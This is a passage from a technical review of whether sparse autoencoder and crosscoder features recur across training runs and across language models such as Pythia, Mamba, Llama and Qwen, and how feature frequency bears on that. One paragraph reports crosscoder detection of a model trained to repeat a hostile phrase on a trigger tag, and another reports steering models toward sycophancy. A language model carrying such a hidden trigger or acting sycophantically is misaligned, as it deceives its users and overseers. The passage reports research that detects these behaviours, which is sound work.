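A shortage of examples probably doesn't explain this floor for most unstable features, because a feature that fires on 0.18% of tokens would fire about 18 million times in 10 billion tokens. The floor may well differ in other models and layers, since the unstable share varied so much between them.

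Other studies also suggest that dictionaries reconstruct activations accurately before their features become reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on small samples of Gemma-2-2B's activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, a dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as the larger run, but only 2% of its features had a strict match in that run. With 50 million, 29% did. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, studied a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but similarity between runs kept rising for more than 1,000 passes.

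Ghosh and colleagues also proved that two dictionaries converge on the same features as the training data grows, if only one set of features minimises the training loss and some other conditions hold. When several sets minimise the loss equally well, as in the plane, the dictionaries may still learn different features even with more data. We would expect a floor if some of GPT-2's features have this kind of ambiguity.

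Gerasimov and colleagues also varied the cosine threshold in their control with an untrained GPT-2 and found that few features were stable and most were unstable over a wide range of thresholds. Automatic explanations did not reveal this instability, because many of the untrained network's features still received high scores. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) likewise found similar explanation scores for trained and random Pythia models in many settings.

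Common words are just as common in the text that the untrained control network receives, so if frequent inputs were enough to make features recur, it should have had many stable features too. But its activations may not contain sparse features for a dictionary to find, so the control can't show whether frequency matters among the features of a trained network.

### Limits of the thresholds and the subspace account

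A stricter cosine threshold lowers the share of stable features and raises the share of unstable ones for every type of dictionary, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main patterns held under reasonable changes to the cutoffs. They caution that their subspace results support one possible mechanism but don't prove that it produces every unstable feature in a real model. Their pooled dictionary was more stable and explained no less variance, but they built it from several runs, so a single run might not achieve the same result.

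Two features that match in direction can also have different effects on a model's output. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in two vision models by removing a feature and, separately, its match from another run. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two effects was at most 25% of the squared size of the first effect. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, and none passed when Li shuffled the matches. Li paired every feature with some partner, however poor, so some of the failures are pairs that wouldn't have counted as matches in the GPT-2 study.

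Even so, a cosine of 0.7 is a lenient standard by this measure. At the layer where the features are removed, the relative error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the two decoder vectors, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' activations, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the smallest possible error is $1 - (c\rho)^2$. Two features with a decoder cosine of 0.7 would therefore have an error of at least 0.51, even if they always fired together. To bring the error down to 0.25, the decoder cosine would have to be at least 0.87.

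## Dictionary features compared between two different networks

Some researchers have compared dictionary features from two different networks and found that many recur, even when the networks have different architectures. There is little direct evidence on whether common features recur more than rare ones. Simple features match better between networks than broad ones, which could be due to differences in how often they fire. In one comparison, features exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, but this difference disappeared when the researchers changed the training loss.

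### Pythia features with counterparts in Mamba

Wang and colleagues trained an L1 dictionary with 24,576 features on the residual stream after every layer of Pythia-160M and of Mamba. Pythia has 12 layers and Mamba has 24, so this gave about 295,000 Pythia features and 590,000 Mamba features. They ran both models on the same 1 million tokens and matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature most correlated with it, whatever its layer.

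More than a quarter of the Pythia features had a correlation above 0.95 with their closest match in Mamba, and more than 55% had a correlation above 0.7. Chance can't explain matches this close, because the average correlation was below 0.2 when Wang and colleagues searched a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity. The best matches also tended to lie at the same relative depth (layer 3 of Pythia with layer 6 of Mamba, for example), although the search covered every layer equally. Neurons matched much less well, and fewer than 15% had a correlation above 0.4.

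Wang and colleagues repeated the search with two other sets of features to judge how much of the remaining mismatch comes from the architecture. One set came from a Pythia model with a different seed and data order. The other came from new dictionaries for the original Pythia model and provides the noise ceiling.

On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, Mamba's score is 0.26 short of perfect. Retraining only the dictionaries produces a shortfall of 0.19, or 73% of that. In the final version of the paper, Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison under several other conditions. All the rows below use SlimPajama, a mixed text collection, except the OpenWebText and code rows.

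| Condition | Mamba | Other Pythia model | New dictionaries, same model | Share of Mamba's shortfall present with new dictionaries alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 73% |
| SlimPajama | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 | 61% |
| Computer code | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 | 76% |
| Dictionaries twice as large | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 | 69% |
| TopK dictionaries | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 | 77% |
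| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 | 59% |

The three comparisons rank in the same order in every row, and dictionary noise always accounts for more than half of the shortfall. The exact share is less certain because Wang and colleagues may not have recalculated the ceiling for code. It is identical to the one for SlimPajama, even though the other two averages differ by about 0.06. The ceiling also depends on dictionary size. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), when only the dictionary changed, 91.8% of features matched with 512-entry dictionaries and 54.5% with 32,768-entry dictionaries.

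### Why the gaps cannot simply be subtracted

Subtracting one average from the next does not reliably separate the effects of the dictionary, the network's seed and the architecture, because the results depend on the direction of the search. On SlimPajama, the average was 0.68 from Pythia to Mamba but 0.74 from Mamba to Pythia. Between the two Pythia models, it was 0.72 in one direction and 0.71 in the other. Subtraction using the Mamba-to-Pythia average would therefore imply that changing the architecture makes features more alike.

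Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to Mamba having a larger share of simple, low-level features, which match more easily. Their results for RWKV, a third architecture, fit this explanation. Mamba features had an average correlation of 0.71 with their best matches in RWKV, while RWKV features averaged 0.55 with theirs in Mamba. The average therefore depends on which features the first model's dictionaries contain, as well as on how much the two models have in common.

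Correlations also tend to multiply rather than add. Suppose each dictionary feature is a noisy copy of a feature in its network and correlates with it at 0.9. If the noise is independent, matching features in two dictionaries for the same network will correlate at $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. If the corresponding features in two networks correlate at 0.94, their dictionary features will correlate at $0.9 \times 0.94 \times 0.9 \approx 0.76$. On these assumptions, dividing by the same-network ceiling of 0.81 correctly removes the dictionary noise, which gives $0.76/0.81 \approx 0.94$ for the other Pythia model and $0.74/0.81 \approx 0.91$ for Mamba.

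Division doesn't solve the problem either if features differ in how reliably a dictionary finds them. A feature that barely recurs between dictionaries for one network has little further to fall when the network changes. Here is an invented example with a chance correlation of 0.20:

| | Ceiling | Between networks | Gap | Gap as a share of the ceiling's height above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
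| Common features | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 20% |
| Rare features | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 33% |

Common features differ more between the networks when the drop in agreement is measured by subtraction, but rare features differ more when it is measured as a share of the agreement that could have been lost. A study of how frequency affects recurrence would therefore need a chance level for each frequency band as well as a ceiling.

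The same problem affects one of Wang and colleagues' main results. For each Pythia feature, they subtracted its best correlation in the other Pythia model from its best correlation in Mamba. The difference was between -0.05 and 0.05 for more than 60% of features, and they conclude that these features are consistently present in both architectures. That conclusion is reasonable for a feature with correlations of 0.95 and 0.96, but a feature with correlations of 0.20 and 0.21 would also have a difference near zero, and it might not be present in either of the other models.

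### Simple features match better than broad ones

Wang and colleagues inspected the matched pairs and found that features with a correlation close to 1 usually responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark, a digit, a letter or a suffix. Features with a broader theme mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, even when both features in a pair seemed to have the same meaning. Most features with correlations below about 0.2 had no discernible meaning.

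To test this more systematically, they showed GPT-4o the ten passages that most strongly activated each feature and asked it to rate the feature's complexity:

| Score | Kind of feature | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single token | An opening bracket |
| 2 | One word in several languages or spellings | Mentions of dogs |
| 3 | A phrase, a category or a sentence structure | Website addresses |
| 4 | High-level semantic structure | Return statements in code |
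| 5 | A unifying theme in diverse contexts | Feelings of togetherness |

Few features scored 5 for complexity. Among the rest, correlations fell as complexity rose, both between Pythia and Mamba and between the two Pythia models. The ratings describe only a feature's strongest activations, so a feature that also responds weakly to many other things could be rated simpler than it is.

Wang and colleagues suggest that two broad features can respond to the same theme but respond most strongly to different instances of it. Suppose a feature in each model fires on the same 1% of tokens, half about joy and half about affection. If one feature has a strength of 3 on joy and 1 on affection, and the other has the reverse, their correlation is about 0.60. If the strengths were 2 and 1, it would be about 0.80. Features for a single token have fewer kinds of instance to differ on, so their correlation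 can be close to 1.

This makes a moderate correlation hard to interpret. The other model may have the same concept with a different emphasis, or only a related concept. For this reason, Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature as specific to one architecture.

### Whether complexity or frequency is responsible

Complexity could be a proxy for frequency, with simpler features firing more often. Commas and digits are very common and have simple features, while passages about togetherness are presumably rare. But simpler features could also be the rarer ones. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, most of them rare, and a feature for one rare token would score 1 for complexity. A feature for a broad theme could respond to hundreds of different tokens and fire far more often.

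Among the pairs of features that Wang and colleagues use as illustrations, those for the phrase "more or less" had a correlation of 0.83, while those for the word "in", mainly where it indicates a location, had a correlation of 0.68. The word is far more common than the phrase, even if we count only its use for locations. Two examples can't establish a trend, but they show that a common feature can match less well than a rare one.

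Wang and colleagues don't break down their correlations by activation frequency, so their results can't separate the two explanations. Separating them would require comparing rare and common features with the same complexity score, and simple and complex features that fire equally often. It would also require more text, because in 1 million tokens a feature that fires on 0.001% of tokens fires only about ten times. Correlations based on so few examples can make rare features look either less or more shared than they are. For example, if two features each fire only once, on the same token, their correlation is almost exactly 1, whatever they represent.

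Between dictionaries for the same model, the relationship between complexity and correlation was weaker, and features with a complexity score of 1 had a lower average correlation than those that scored 2. Complex features therefore seem to lose more agreement than simple ones when the network changes, which dictionary noise alone would not explain. This kind of comparison with the ceiling is missing for frequency. Wang and colleagues show it for complexity only in a plot, and the limits on comparing gaps apply here too.

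That clue also reduces an apparent conflict with Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the GPT-2 features that failed to recur between dictionaries often responded to fragments of words. Wang and colleagues found that single-token features match best between different models, but not between different dictionaries for the same model. The two studies also define a match differently. Two features for the same token can have nearly identical activations, and so a correlation near 1, even if their decoder vectors point in fairly different directions. Searching every layer also makes a good match easier to find, because several layers may have a feature for the same token.

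Depth may also affect how closely features match. Correlations fell from Pythia's early layers to its later ones, much as agreement between image networks declines with depth. Wang and colleagues infer that later features are more complex, but later layers might also differ between networks for other reasons. They also acknowledge that dictionaries find only some of a model's features, and that the rare features dictionaries miss may behave differently across models.

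### Matching after a rotation

Another method is to apply one dictionary to both networks. This removes the noise from training two dictionaries, but the networks first need a common set of coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) took this approach, using the rotation that best maps one model's activations onto another's, according to the summary in *Features of SAEs are universal*, the post about nine copies of Pythia-70m.

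After the rotation, a dictionary from one copy explained 85% to 99% of the variance in another copy's activations, depending on the layer. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, which suggests that the seed determines a model's coordinates almost arbitrarily.

But good reconstruction doesn't show that the models share individual features. In a much smaller model, McCann gave a dictionary random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the model's activations, and the dictionary still explained 94% to 98% of the variance. So a rotation that aligns the main directions of variance could restore reconstruction even if the features differed.

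How features fire is more informative. McCann applied the same dictionary to two copies of Pythia-70m and correlated each feature's activations in one copy with its activations in the other:

| | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation, by layer | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Features with a correlation above 0.5, by layer | 0% to 8% | 15% to 51% |

These correlations are well below the 0.72 to 0.76 that Wang and colleagues found between two Pythia-160M models. One reason is that McCann compared each feature only with itself at the same layer, while Wang and colleagues took the best match from every layer. The dictionaries may also have been poor, since McCann trained and evaluated them on only 65,536 tokens.

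Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. When McCann trained a separate dictionary on each copy, the average cosine between a decoder vector and its match was between 0.91 and 0.93 at intermediate layers, without any rotation. If the coordinates differ by a random rotation, even the best match among several thousand vectors in 512 dimensions should have a cosine below about 0.2. The cosines may be high because the dictionaries started from the same weights and changed little during their short training. If so, we can infer little about the models from these cosines.

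McCann doesn't report these results by frequency. If common features did match better, the rotation could be the cause, because the fitting procedure minimises total squared error and so aligns high-variance directions most accurately. A rare, weak feature contributes little to that error and could end up misaligned even if both models have it.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired features by the correlation of their activations, then compared how the paired decoder vectors were arranged in each model. They used measures that rotation doesn't affect, so they didn't need to fit one. One measure, SVCCA, reduces each set of vectors to its main directions of variance and averages the correlations between the best-aligned combinations of those directions. For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one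 of Gemma-2-9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between every pair of features in one model with the corresponding distances in the other, gave 0.195.

These scores describe a selected minority of features, typically about 20% of the pairs Lan and colleagues started with. They removed features that responded mainly to spaces, line breaks, punctuation or end-of-text markers, because these greatly lowered the scores. Such tokens are among the most common in any text, so if common features simply recurred more, these features should have raised the scores. But some of them may have been poorly paired, and the samples of 22,500 to 30,000 tokens were too small to include many rare features. The result also doesn't contradict the near-perfect matches that Wang and colleagues found for punctuation, because features can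 fire on the same tokens without having the same position relative to other features.

### One dictionary trained on two models

A crosscoder avoids matching altogether. It is a single dictionary that reconstructs the activations of two models at once, with one list of feature strengths but a separate decoder vector for each model. In 2025, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, described preliminary results from using crosscoders at Anthropic to compare a base model with its own fine-tuned version. For models $A$ and $B$, the loss is

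$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{m \in \{A,B\}} \lVert x^m - \hat{x}^m \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\big(\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ are its decoder vectors. The loss is like that of an ordinary L1 dictionary, except that it covers both models and its penalty also grows with the lengths of the decoder vectors.

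Adding the lengths of a feature's two decoder vectors separately allows features to become exclusive to one model. If a feature has a decoder vector of length 1 in A and 0.1 in B, the short vector adds 0.1 to the sum. If the loss instead used the length of the two vectors joined, $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 1.005$, the short vector would add only 0.005. When the lengths are added separately, training tends to shrink the short vector to zero unless it helps reconstruct B.

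Mishra-Sharma and colleagues classified features by relative length:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$$

A feature that contributes equally to both models has a value of 0.5, and features above 0.95 or below 0.05 count as exclusive to one model. These exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. Taken at face value, this means that features that fire often are much less likely to recur across the two models than features that fire rarely.

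### How scarce capacity makes exclusive features fire often

To find the cause, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues made artificial activations for two models from a known set of shared and exclusive features. They then trained crosscoders with different amounts of capacity:

| | Ample capacity | Scarce capacity |
|---|---|---|
| True shared features | 300 | 500 |
| True exclusive features, per model | 75 | 100 |
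| Total true features | 450 | 700 |
| Crosscoder entries | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Do exclusive features fire more often than shared ones? | No | Yes |

The difference appeared even though the smaller crosscoder still had more entries than there were true features, so capacity need not run out completely.

Their explanation is that shared features have an advantage over exclusive ones in competing for dictionary entries. If representing a concept reduces one model's reconstruction error by $b$ and adds a sparsity penalty of $c$, an exclusive feature has a net benefit of $b - c$ and a shared one has a net benefit of $2(b - c)$. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) gives an example in which a crosscoder selects the most useful features on each batch. A shared feature that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, is selected ahead of an exclusive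 one that reduces it by 1.0 in one model.

An exclusive feature can make up for this disadvantage by covering several concepts. If ten concepts are each present on 0.1% of tokens, an entry that combines them fires on about 1%, ten times as often as a shared entry for one equally common concept. As with neurons, a high firing rate can therefore reflect a mix of concepts rather than one common concept. Competition could also leave the rarer exclusive concepts without entries, so that only the most common ones are detected.

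To reduce the competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of the crosscoder's 250,000 entries as permanently shared. Each of these has the same decoder vector in both models and a much smaller sparsity penalty. The penalty term becomes

$$\lambda_s \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\lVert d_i \rVert + \lambda_f \sum_{i \in F} f_i(x)\big(\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert\big)$$

where $S$ is the set of permanently shared entries, $F$ contains the rest, and $\lambda_s$ is 0.1 to 0.2 times $\lambda_f$. The lower penalty lets the entries in $S$ fire often and account for much of what the models have in common, which leaves more room for exclusive features.

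With this change, exclusive features fired about as often as shared ones, and most of them had a single clear meaning. In the fine-tuned model, they mainly concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour. The researchers also compared a helpful model with one that others had trained to repeat a hostile phrase when it saw a particular tag. About 90% of the exclusive features related to that behaviour. Since neither language model changed, the tenfold difference must have come from how the crosscoder divided its entries.

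The base model and its fine-tuned version were also not trained independently, so this evidence has the same limitation as Kaushik and colleagues' results for adapters. A feature exclusive to one model indicates something that fine-tuning changed, while a shared feature may simply have survived from the base model.

### Crosscoders for separately trained models

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared models from different families, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. In an ordinary crosscoder with 131,072 features, almost no features were exclusive to one model. Even the 500 features most weighted toward Llama had an average relative length of 0.89, below the 0.95 cutoff that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used.

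This can't be used to estimate how many features the two families share, because the loss favours shared features. Jiralerspong and Bricken demonstrated the bias with artificial data in which 2.5% of the concepts were exclusive to each model. All three types of crosscoder they tested learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones. They therefore designed a crosscoder that reserves some entries for each model and prevents those entries from reconstructing the other. It found more of the true exclusive concepts, but it usually also wrongly labelled more features as exclusive.

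A steering experiment gives better evidence that many of the shared features are real. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that made Llama more sycophantic, found the shared features most similar to it, and combined those features' Qwen decoder vectors into a new direction. Adding that direction to Qwen's activations made its answers sycophantic in much the same way.

The reserved Qwen entries included a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and the reserved Llama entries included one for American exceptionalism. Steering with each feature strongly affected the model it came from and had almost no effect on the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken caution that this result concerns the models' representations rather than their knowledge. Llama may well have the concept of alignment with the Chinese Communist Party without having a single direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

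They also trained the same crosscoder from three seeds. The broad feature for party alignment appeared in all three runs. Narrower features, such as one for claims about the sovereignty of Taiwan, appeared in two, as did the feature for American exceptionalism. The broad feature may fire more often than the narrow ones, but a handful of features in three runs is too little evidence to tell whether that is why it recurs. These runs retrained only the crosscoder, so they measure how reliably the method finds a difference between two fixed models.

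## Sampling error, limited capacity and ambiguous directions as explanations

The main studies that bear on frequency disagree about the sign of the gradient:

| Study | What changed between runs | What "frequency" meant | Matching rule | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wendlandt and colleagues | Word embeddings, mostly across texts and algorithms | Word count | Shared nearest neighbours | Weakly positive |
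| Lee and Sun | Word embeddings | Concept count | Shared nearest neighbours | Weakly positive |
| Fehlauer and colleagues | Language models | Frequency of the next token | None (compared predictions) | Positive |
| Guth and Ménard | Image networks | Variance of the weights | Eigenvectors after a rotation | Positive |
| Mahner and colleagues | Image networks of many designs | Contribution to the similarity table | One-to-one, squared cosine | None |
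| Gurnee and colleagues | Language models | Neuron's firing rate | Best correlation in any layer, minus chance | Negative |
| Song and colleagues | Dictionaries | Lower of the pair's two firing rates | One-to-one, decoder cosine | Positive |
| Paulo and Belrose | Dictionaries | Firing rate in one run | One-to-one, encoder and decoder cosines of at least 0.7 | Positive at the extremes, negative in between |
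| Gerasimov and colleagues | Dictionaries | Firing rate | Nearest neighbour, decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | Positive |
| Lim and colleagues | Dictionaries | Firing rate | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | Weak or none |
| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | Base model and its fine-tuned version | Firing rate | Relative decoder length | Negative, then none after a change to the loss |

Only the three studies of word embeddings and next-token predictions count how often something occurs in text, and all of them find a positive relationship between frequency and recurrence. The other studies use a property of the learned unit, such as how often it fires or how much variance it carries, and their results range from positive to negative.

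A positive gradient, in which common features recur more than rare ones, could arise even if networks don't share a principled core of common features. Rare features may have too few examples for researchers to measure them or for networks to learn them well. High-variance directions are usually easier to estimate than low-variance ones. A dictionary may have too few entries to include the rarer concepts, and several sets of directions may describe the same activations equally well. Each explanation predicts something different, and each fits some rows of the table better than others.

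### Too few firings to measure a match

Suppose a feature fires once per 100,000 tokens. It will fire about 10 times in 1 million tokens and 1,000 times in 100 million. Suppose also that its counterpart in another run fires on half of the same tokens, a true overlap of $p = 0.5$. With $n$ firings, the standard error of the measured overlap is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a pair of features with a true overlap of 50%, the standard error of the measured overlap is 0.16 with 10 firings and 0.016 with 1,000. If a study required a measured overlap of at least 70%, this pair would pass by chance 17% of the time with 10 firings, and a pair with a true overlap of 80% would fail 12% of the time. With 1,000 firings, both mistakes would be extremely rare.

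These errors can raise or lower the measured overlap, but choosing the best match biases it upward. Suppose ten candidates each have a true overlap of 50% with the feature, and their errors are independent. With 10 firings, the best of the ten will have a measured overlap of 74% on average. With 1,000 firings, the average will be 52%.

Even unrelated features overlap somewhat by chance. Suppose 16,384 features fire at random, each on 0.4% of tokens. For a rare feature that fires 10 times, the best match among them will usually coincide with 2 of those firings, an overlap of 20%. For a feature that fires 1,000 times, the best match will coincide with about 14, or 1.4%.

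Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, describe the same bias in studies that compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best score. If the two networks are unrelated, the expected best score is at most

$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $\mu$ is the average chance score, $\sigma$ measures how much chance scores vary, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $C$ is a constant. The bound grows slowly with $M$. Going from 100 comparisons to 10,000 increases the added term by only about 41%. But it grows in direct proportion to $\sigma$, which is larger for rare features because they have fewer firings.

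Measurement error therefore tends to make rare features look more shared than they are. On its own, it would weaken a positive gradient or create a negative one, so it is a poor explanation for the positive gradients in the table. It also can't affect the similarity scores in most of the dictionary studies, because researchers compute the cosine between two decoder vectors from the weights alone. They need text only to estimate how often each feature fires. Errors in those estimates put some features in the wrong frequency band, which usually flattens a gradient.

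The bias matters more for studies that correlate activations. The comparison of Pythia with Mamba used 1 million tokens, so any analysis of its rarest features would have the same errors as the 10-firing example. Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens, which is probably enough to rule out this bias as the main reason for their negative gradient.

### Too few examples to learn from

More test text can make the measurement of a feature precise, but it can't make up for a shortage of training examples, which can leave the feature itself poorly determined.

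Within one dictionary, some features have far more training examples than others. Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens. If firing rates were similar during training, features in their rarest band fired between 50 and 1,200 times, and those in their most frequent band between 13 million and 296 million times. If each run had drawn its own sample of text, a feature with 50 examples could easily have been learned differently each time.

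But differences in sampling can't explain the disagreement between runs in the experiments by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues, because every run received the same data in the same order. A feature with only 50 examples had the same 50 examples in every run. If training always reached the dictionary that best fits the data, and there were only one such dictionary, all the runs would have learned the same features, even if some were poor estimates. The runs differed only in their starting weights, so any disagreement must come from how training proceeds from those weights.

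Rarity could still matter in such an experiment, because a feature that seldom fires receives few updates and may stay close to its random starting direction. If so, longer training should help. It does, but the floor of about 8% in GPT-2 means that too few updates can't explain every unstable feature.

### Why high-variance directions are easier to reproduce

Some studies compare high-variance directions instead of frequent features. There is a mathematical reason to expect these directions to agree better between runs, even if no direction is more fundamental than another.

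Suppose $\Sigma$ is the true covariance matrix of some activations and $\hat{\Sigma}$ is an estimate from one run. Let $v_j$ be the eigenvector of $\Sigma$ with the $j$th largest eigenvalue $\lambda_j$, and $\hat{v}_j$ the corresponding eigenvector of $\hat{\Sigma}$. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits the angle between them. In the form that Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, derived, it is

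$$\sin\theta(\hat{v}_j, v_j) \le \frac{2\,\lVert \hat{\Sigma} - \Sigma \rVert_{\mathrm{op}}}{\min(\lambda_{j-1}-\lambda_j,\ \lambda_j-\lambda_{j+1})}$$

The numerator is twice the size of the estimation error, measured as the greatest length it can give a vector of length 1. The denominator is the gap between the direction's eigenvalue and the nearest other eigenvalue.

If three directions have variances of 10, 2 and 1.8, and the error has size 0.1, the gap for the strongest direction is 8. The sine of its angle is then at most 0.2/8 = 0.025, which is an angle of about 1.4°. For the direction with a variance of 2, the gap is only 0.2, so the bound on the sine is 0.2/0.2 = 1, which allows any angle up to the maximum of 90°.

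The actual rotation depends on which directions the error mixes. An error of 0.1 that mixes the two weaker directions turns each of them by 22.5°, while one that mixes the strongest with the next strongest turns them by only 0.7°. Two runs can also have errors in opposite directions, which doubles the angle between them:

| Size of error | Cosine between runs, variance of 10 | Cosine between runs, variance of 2 |
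|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9997 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.999 | 0.45 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the strong direction recurs easily in both rows, but the weaker one recurs only in the top row.

A direction's stability depends on the gap between its variance and the nearest other variance, rather than on the size of its variance. If the variances were 10, 9.8 and 2, the two strongest directions would be the unstable ones. This fits Guth and Ménard's observation that eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues sometimes swapped order. Strong directions tend to have larger gaps because eigenvalues usually get closer together as they get smaller. If the $r$th eigenvalue is $1/r$, for example, the gap to the next eigenvalue is 0.5 for the largest and about 0.009 for the tenth.

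The theorem also covers whole subspaces. In the example with variances of 10, 2 and 1.8, a gap of 8 separates the strongest direction from the plane containing the two weaker ones, so the plane is stable even though the directions within it aren't.

The Davis–Kahan bound describes the worst case. Tran and Vu (2025), in *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition*, derived a bound that works better when the error is unrelated to the matrix, so weak directions may often be more stable than the classical bound implies. Training dynamics give another reason to expect strong directions to agree. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, point out that gradient descent on a linear model converges first along the input directions with the most variance. If training stops early, the strong directions will be closer to their final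 values than the weak ones.

This explanation fits Guth and Ménard's results well because they compared eigenvectors. It applies less directly to dictionary features, which aren't eigenvectors and needn't be perpendicular to each other. It also predicts that features carrying more variance should recur more, and that frequency matters only because features that fire more often tend to carry more variance.

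### Similarity measures that mostly reflect the strongest directions

Many studies summarise the similarity of two networks in a single number, often by centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks. To compute the linear version, researchers run both networks on the same $n$ inputs and subtract the average from each column of activations, which gives matrices $X$ and $Y$. Then

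$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

Splitting each matrix into its principal components, the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, shows what this number depends on:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i \cdot w_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ are proportional to the variances of the components, and $u_i$ and $w_j$ are vectors of the inputs' positions along them, scaled to length 1. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) describes linear CKA as comparing every pair of components and weighting each comparison by the variance the two explain.

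Suppose two networks both have one component with a variance of 10 and ten components with a variance of 1 each. If they share only the strong component, CKA is $100/110 \approx 0.91$, even though ten of the eleven components don't match. If they share only the ten weak components, CKA is $10/110 \approx 0.09$. The shared components account for half of the total variance in both cases.

*Geometric Stability* (2026) reports the same sensitivity in synthetic data, where removing the strongest component lowered CKA with the original from 1.0 to 0.27. In the example above, removing the strong component from one of two identical copies would lower CKA from 1 to 0.30.

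Removing weak components changes CKA much less. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) reports an experiment that deleted components from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with the weakest. CKA didn't detect the change until 97% of the components were gone. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier using the layer had dropped from 80% to 63% (guessing would score 50%). A measure based on the best rotation between the two representations detected the change when about 85% were gone and accuracy was 70%.

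In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) adjusted random noise to make it as similar as possible to recordings from monkeys' brains. When they maximised CKA, the noise matched the strongest component early, and weaker ones only once the score was already high. CKA could be near its maximum while the adjusted noise still lacked information about the monkeys' task.

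This weighting gives rare features very little influence on the CKA score. If two features fire equally strongly, one on 10% of tokens and the other on 0.1%, the common one has about 90 times the variance. A matching component's contribution to CKA grows with the square of its variance, so the common feature would count about 8,100 times as much if each feature were its own component. CKA can therefore be high whether all of the rare features recur or none do.

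Gröger and colleagues found another problem with CKA, which is that unrelated networks can score well above zero. The chance score grows roughly in proportion to $d/n$, the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs, so wider networks look more alike. Deeper networks also look more alike when researchers report the best pair of layers. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects with the same kind of shuffling as Mahner and colleagues, repeating the whole search over layers on each shuffled version.

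Gröger and colleagues used this correction to retest the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow more capable, even when some process images and others text. They compared 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model on 1,024 images with accompanying text. The correction reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and they saw no systematic increase in corrected CKA with model size. They also measured the overlap between each input's ten nearest neighbours in the two models, much as Wendlandt and colleagues did for words. The correlation between this overlap and capability stayed near 0.85 after correction.

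Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. Their correction removes chance similarity but still weights directions by variance, so a corrected CKA score mostly reflects the directions with the most variance. Kornblith and colleagues note that distances between inputs depend mainly on the largest principal components, so nearest neighbours also depend on variance. We therefore can't learn much from either measure about whether weak or rare features recur.

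The dictionary studies in the table avoid this problem because they compare features one at a time and count each equally, however much variance it explains. Their gradients therefore need another explanation.

### Limited capacity and the frequency threshold

The best evidence about dictionary capacity comes from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, then checked which concepts had a feature of their own.

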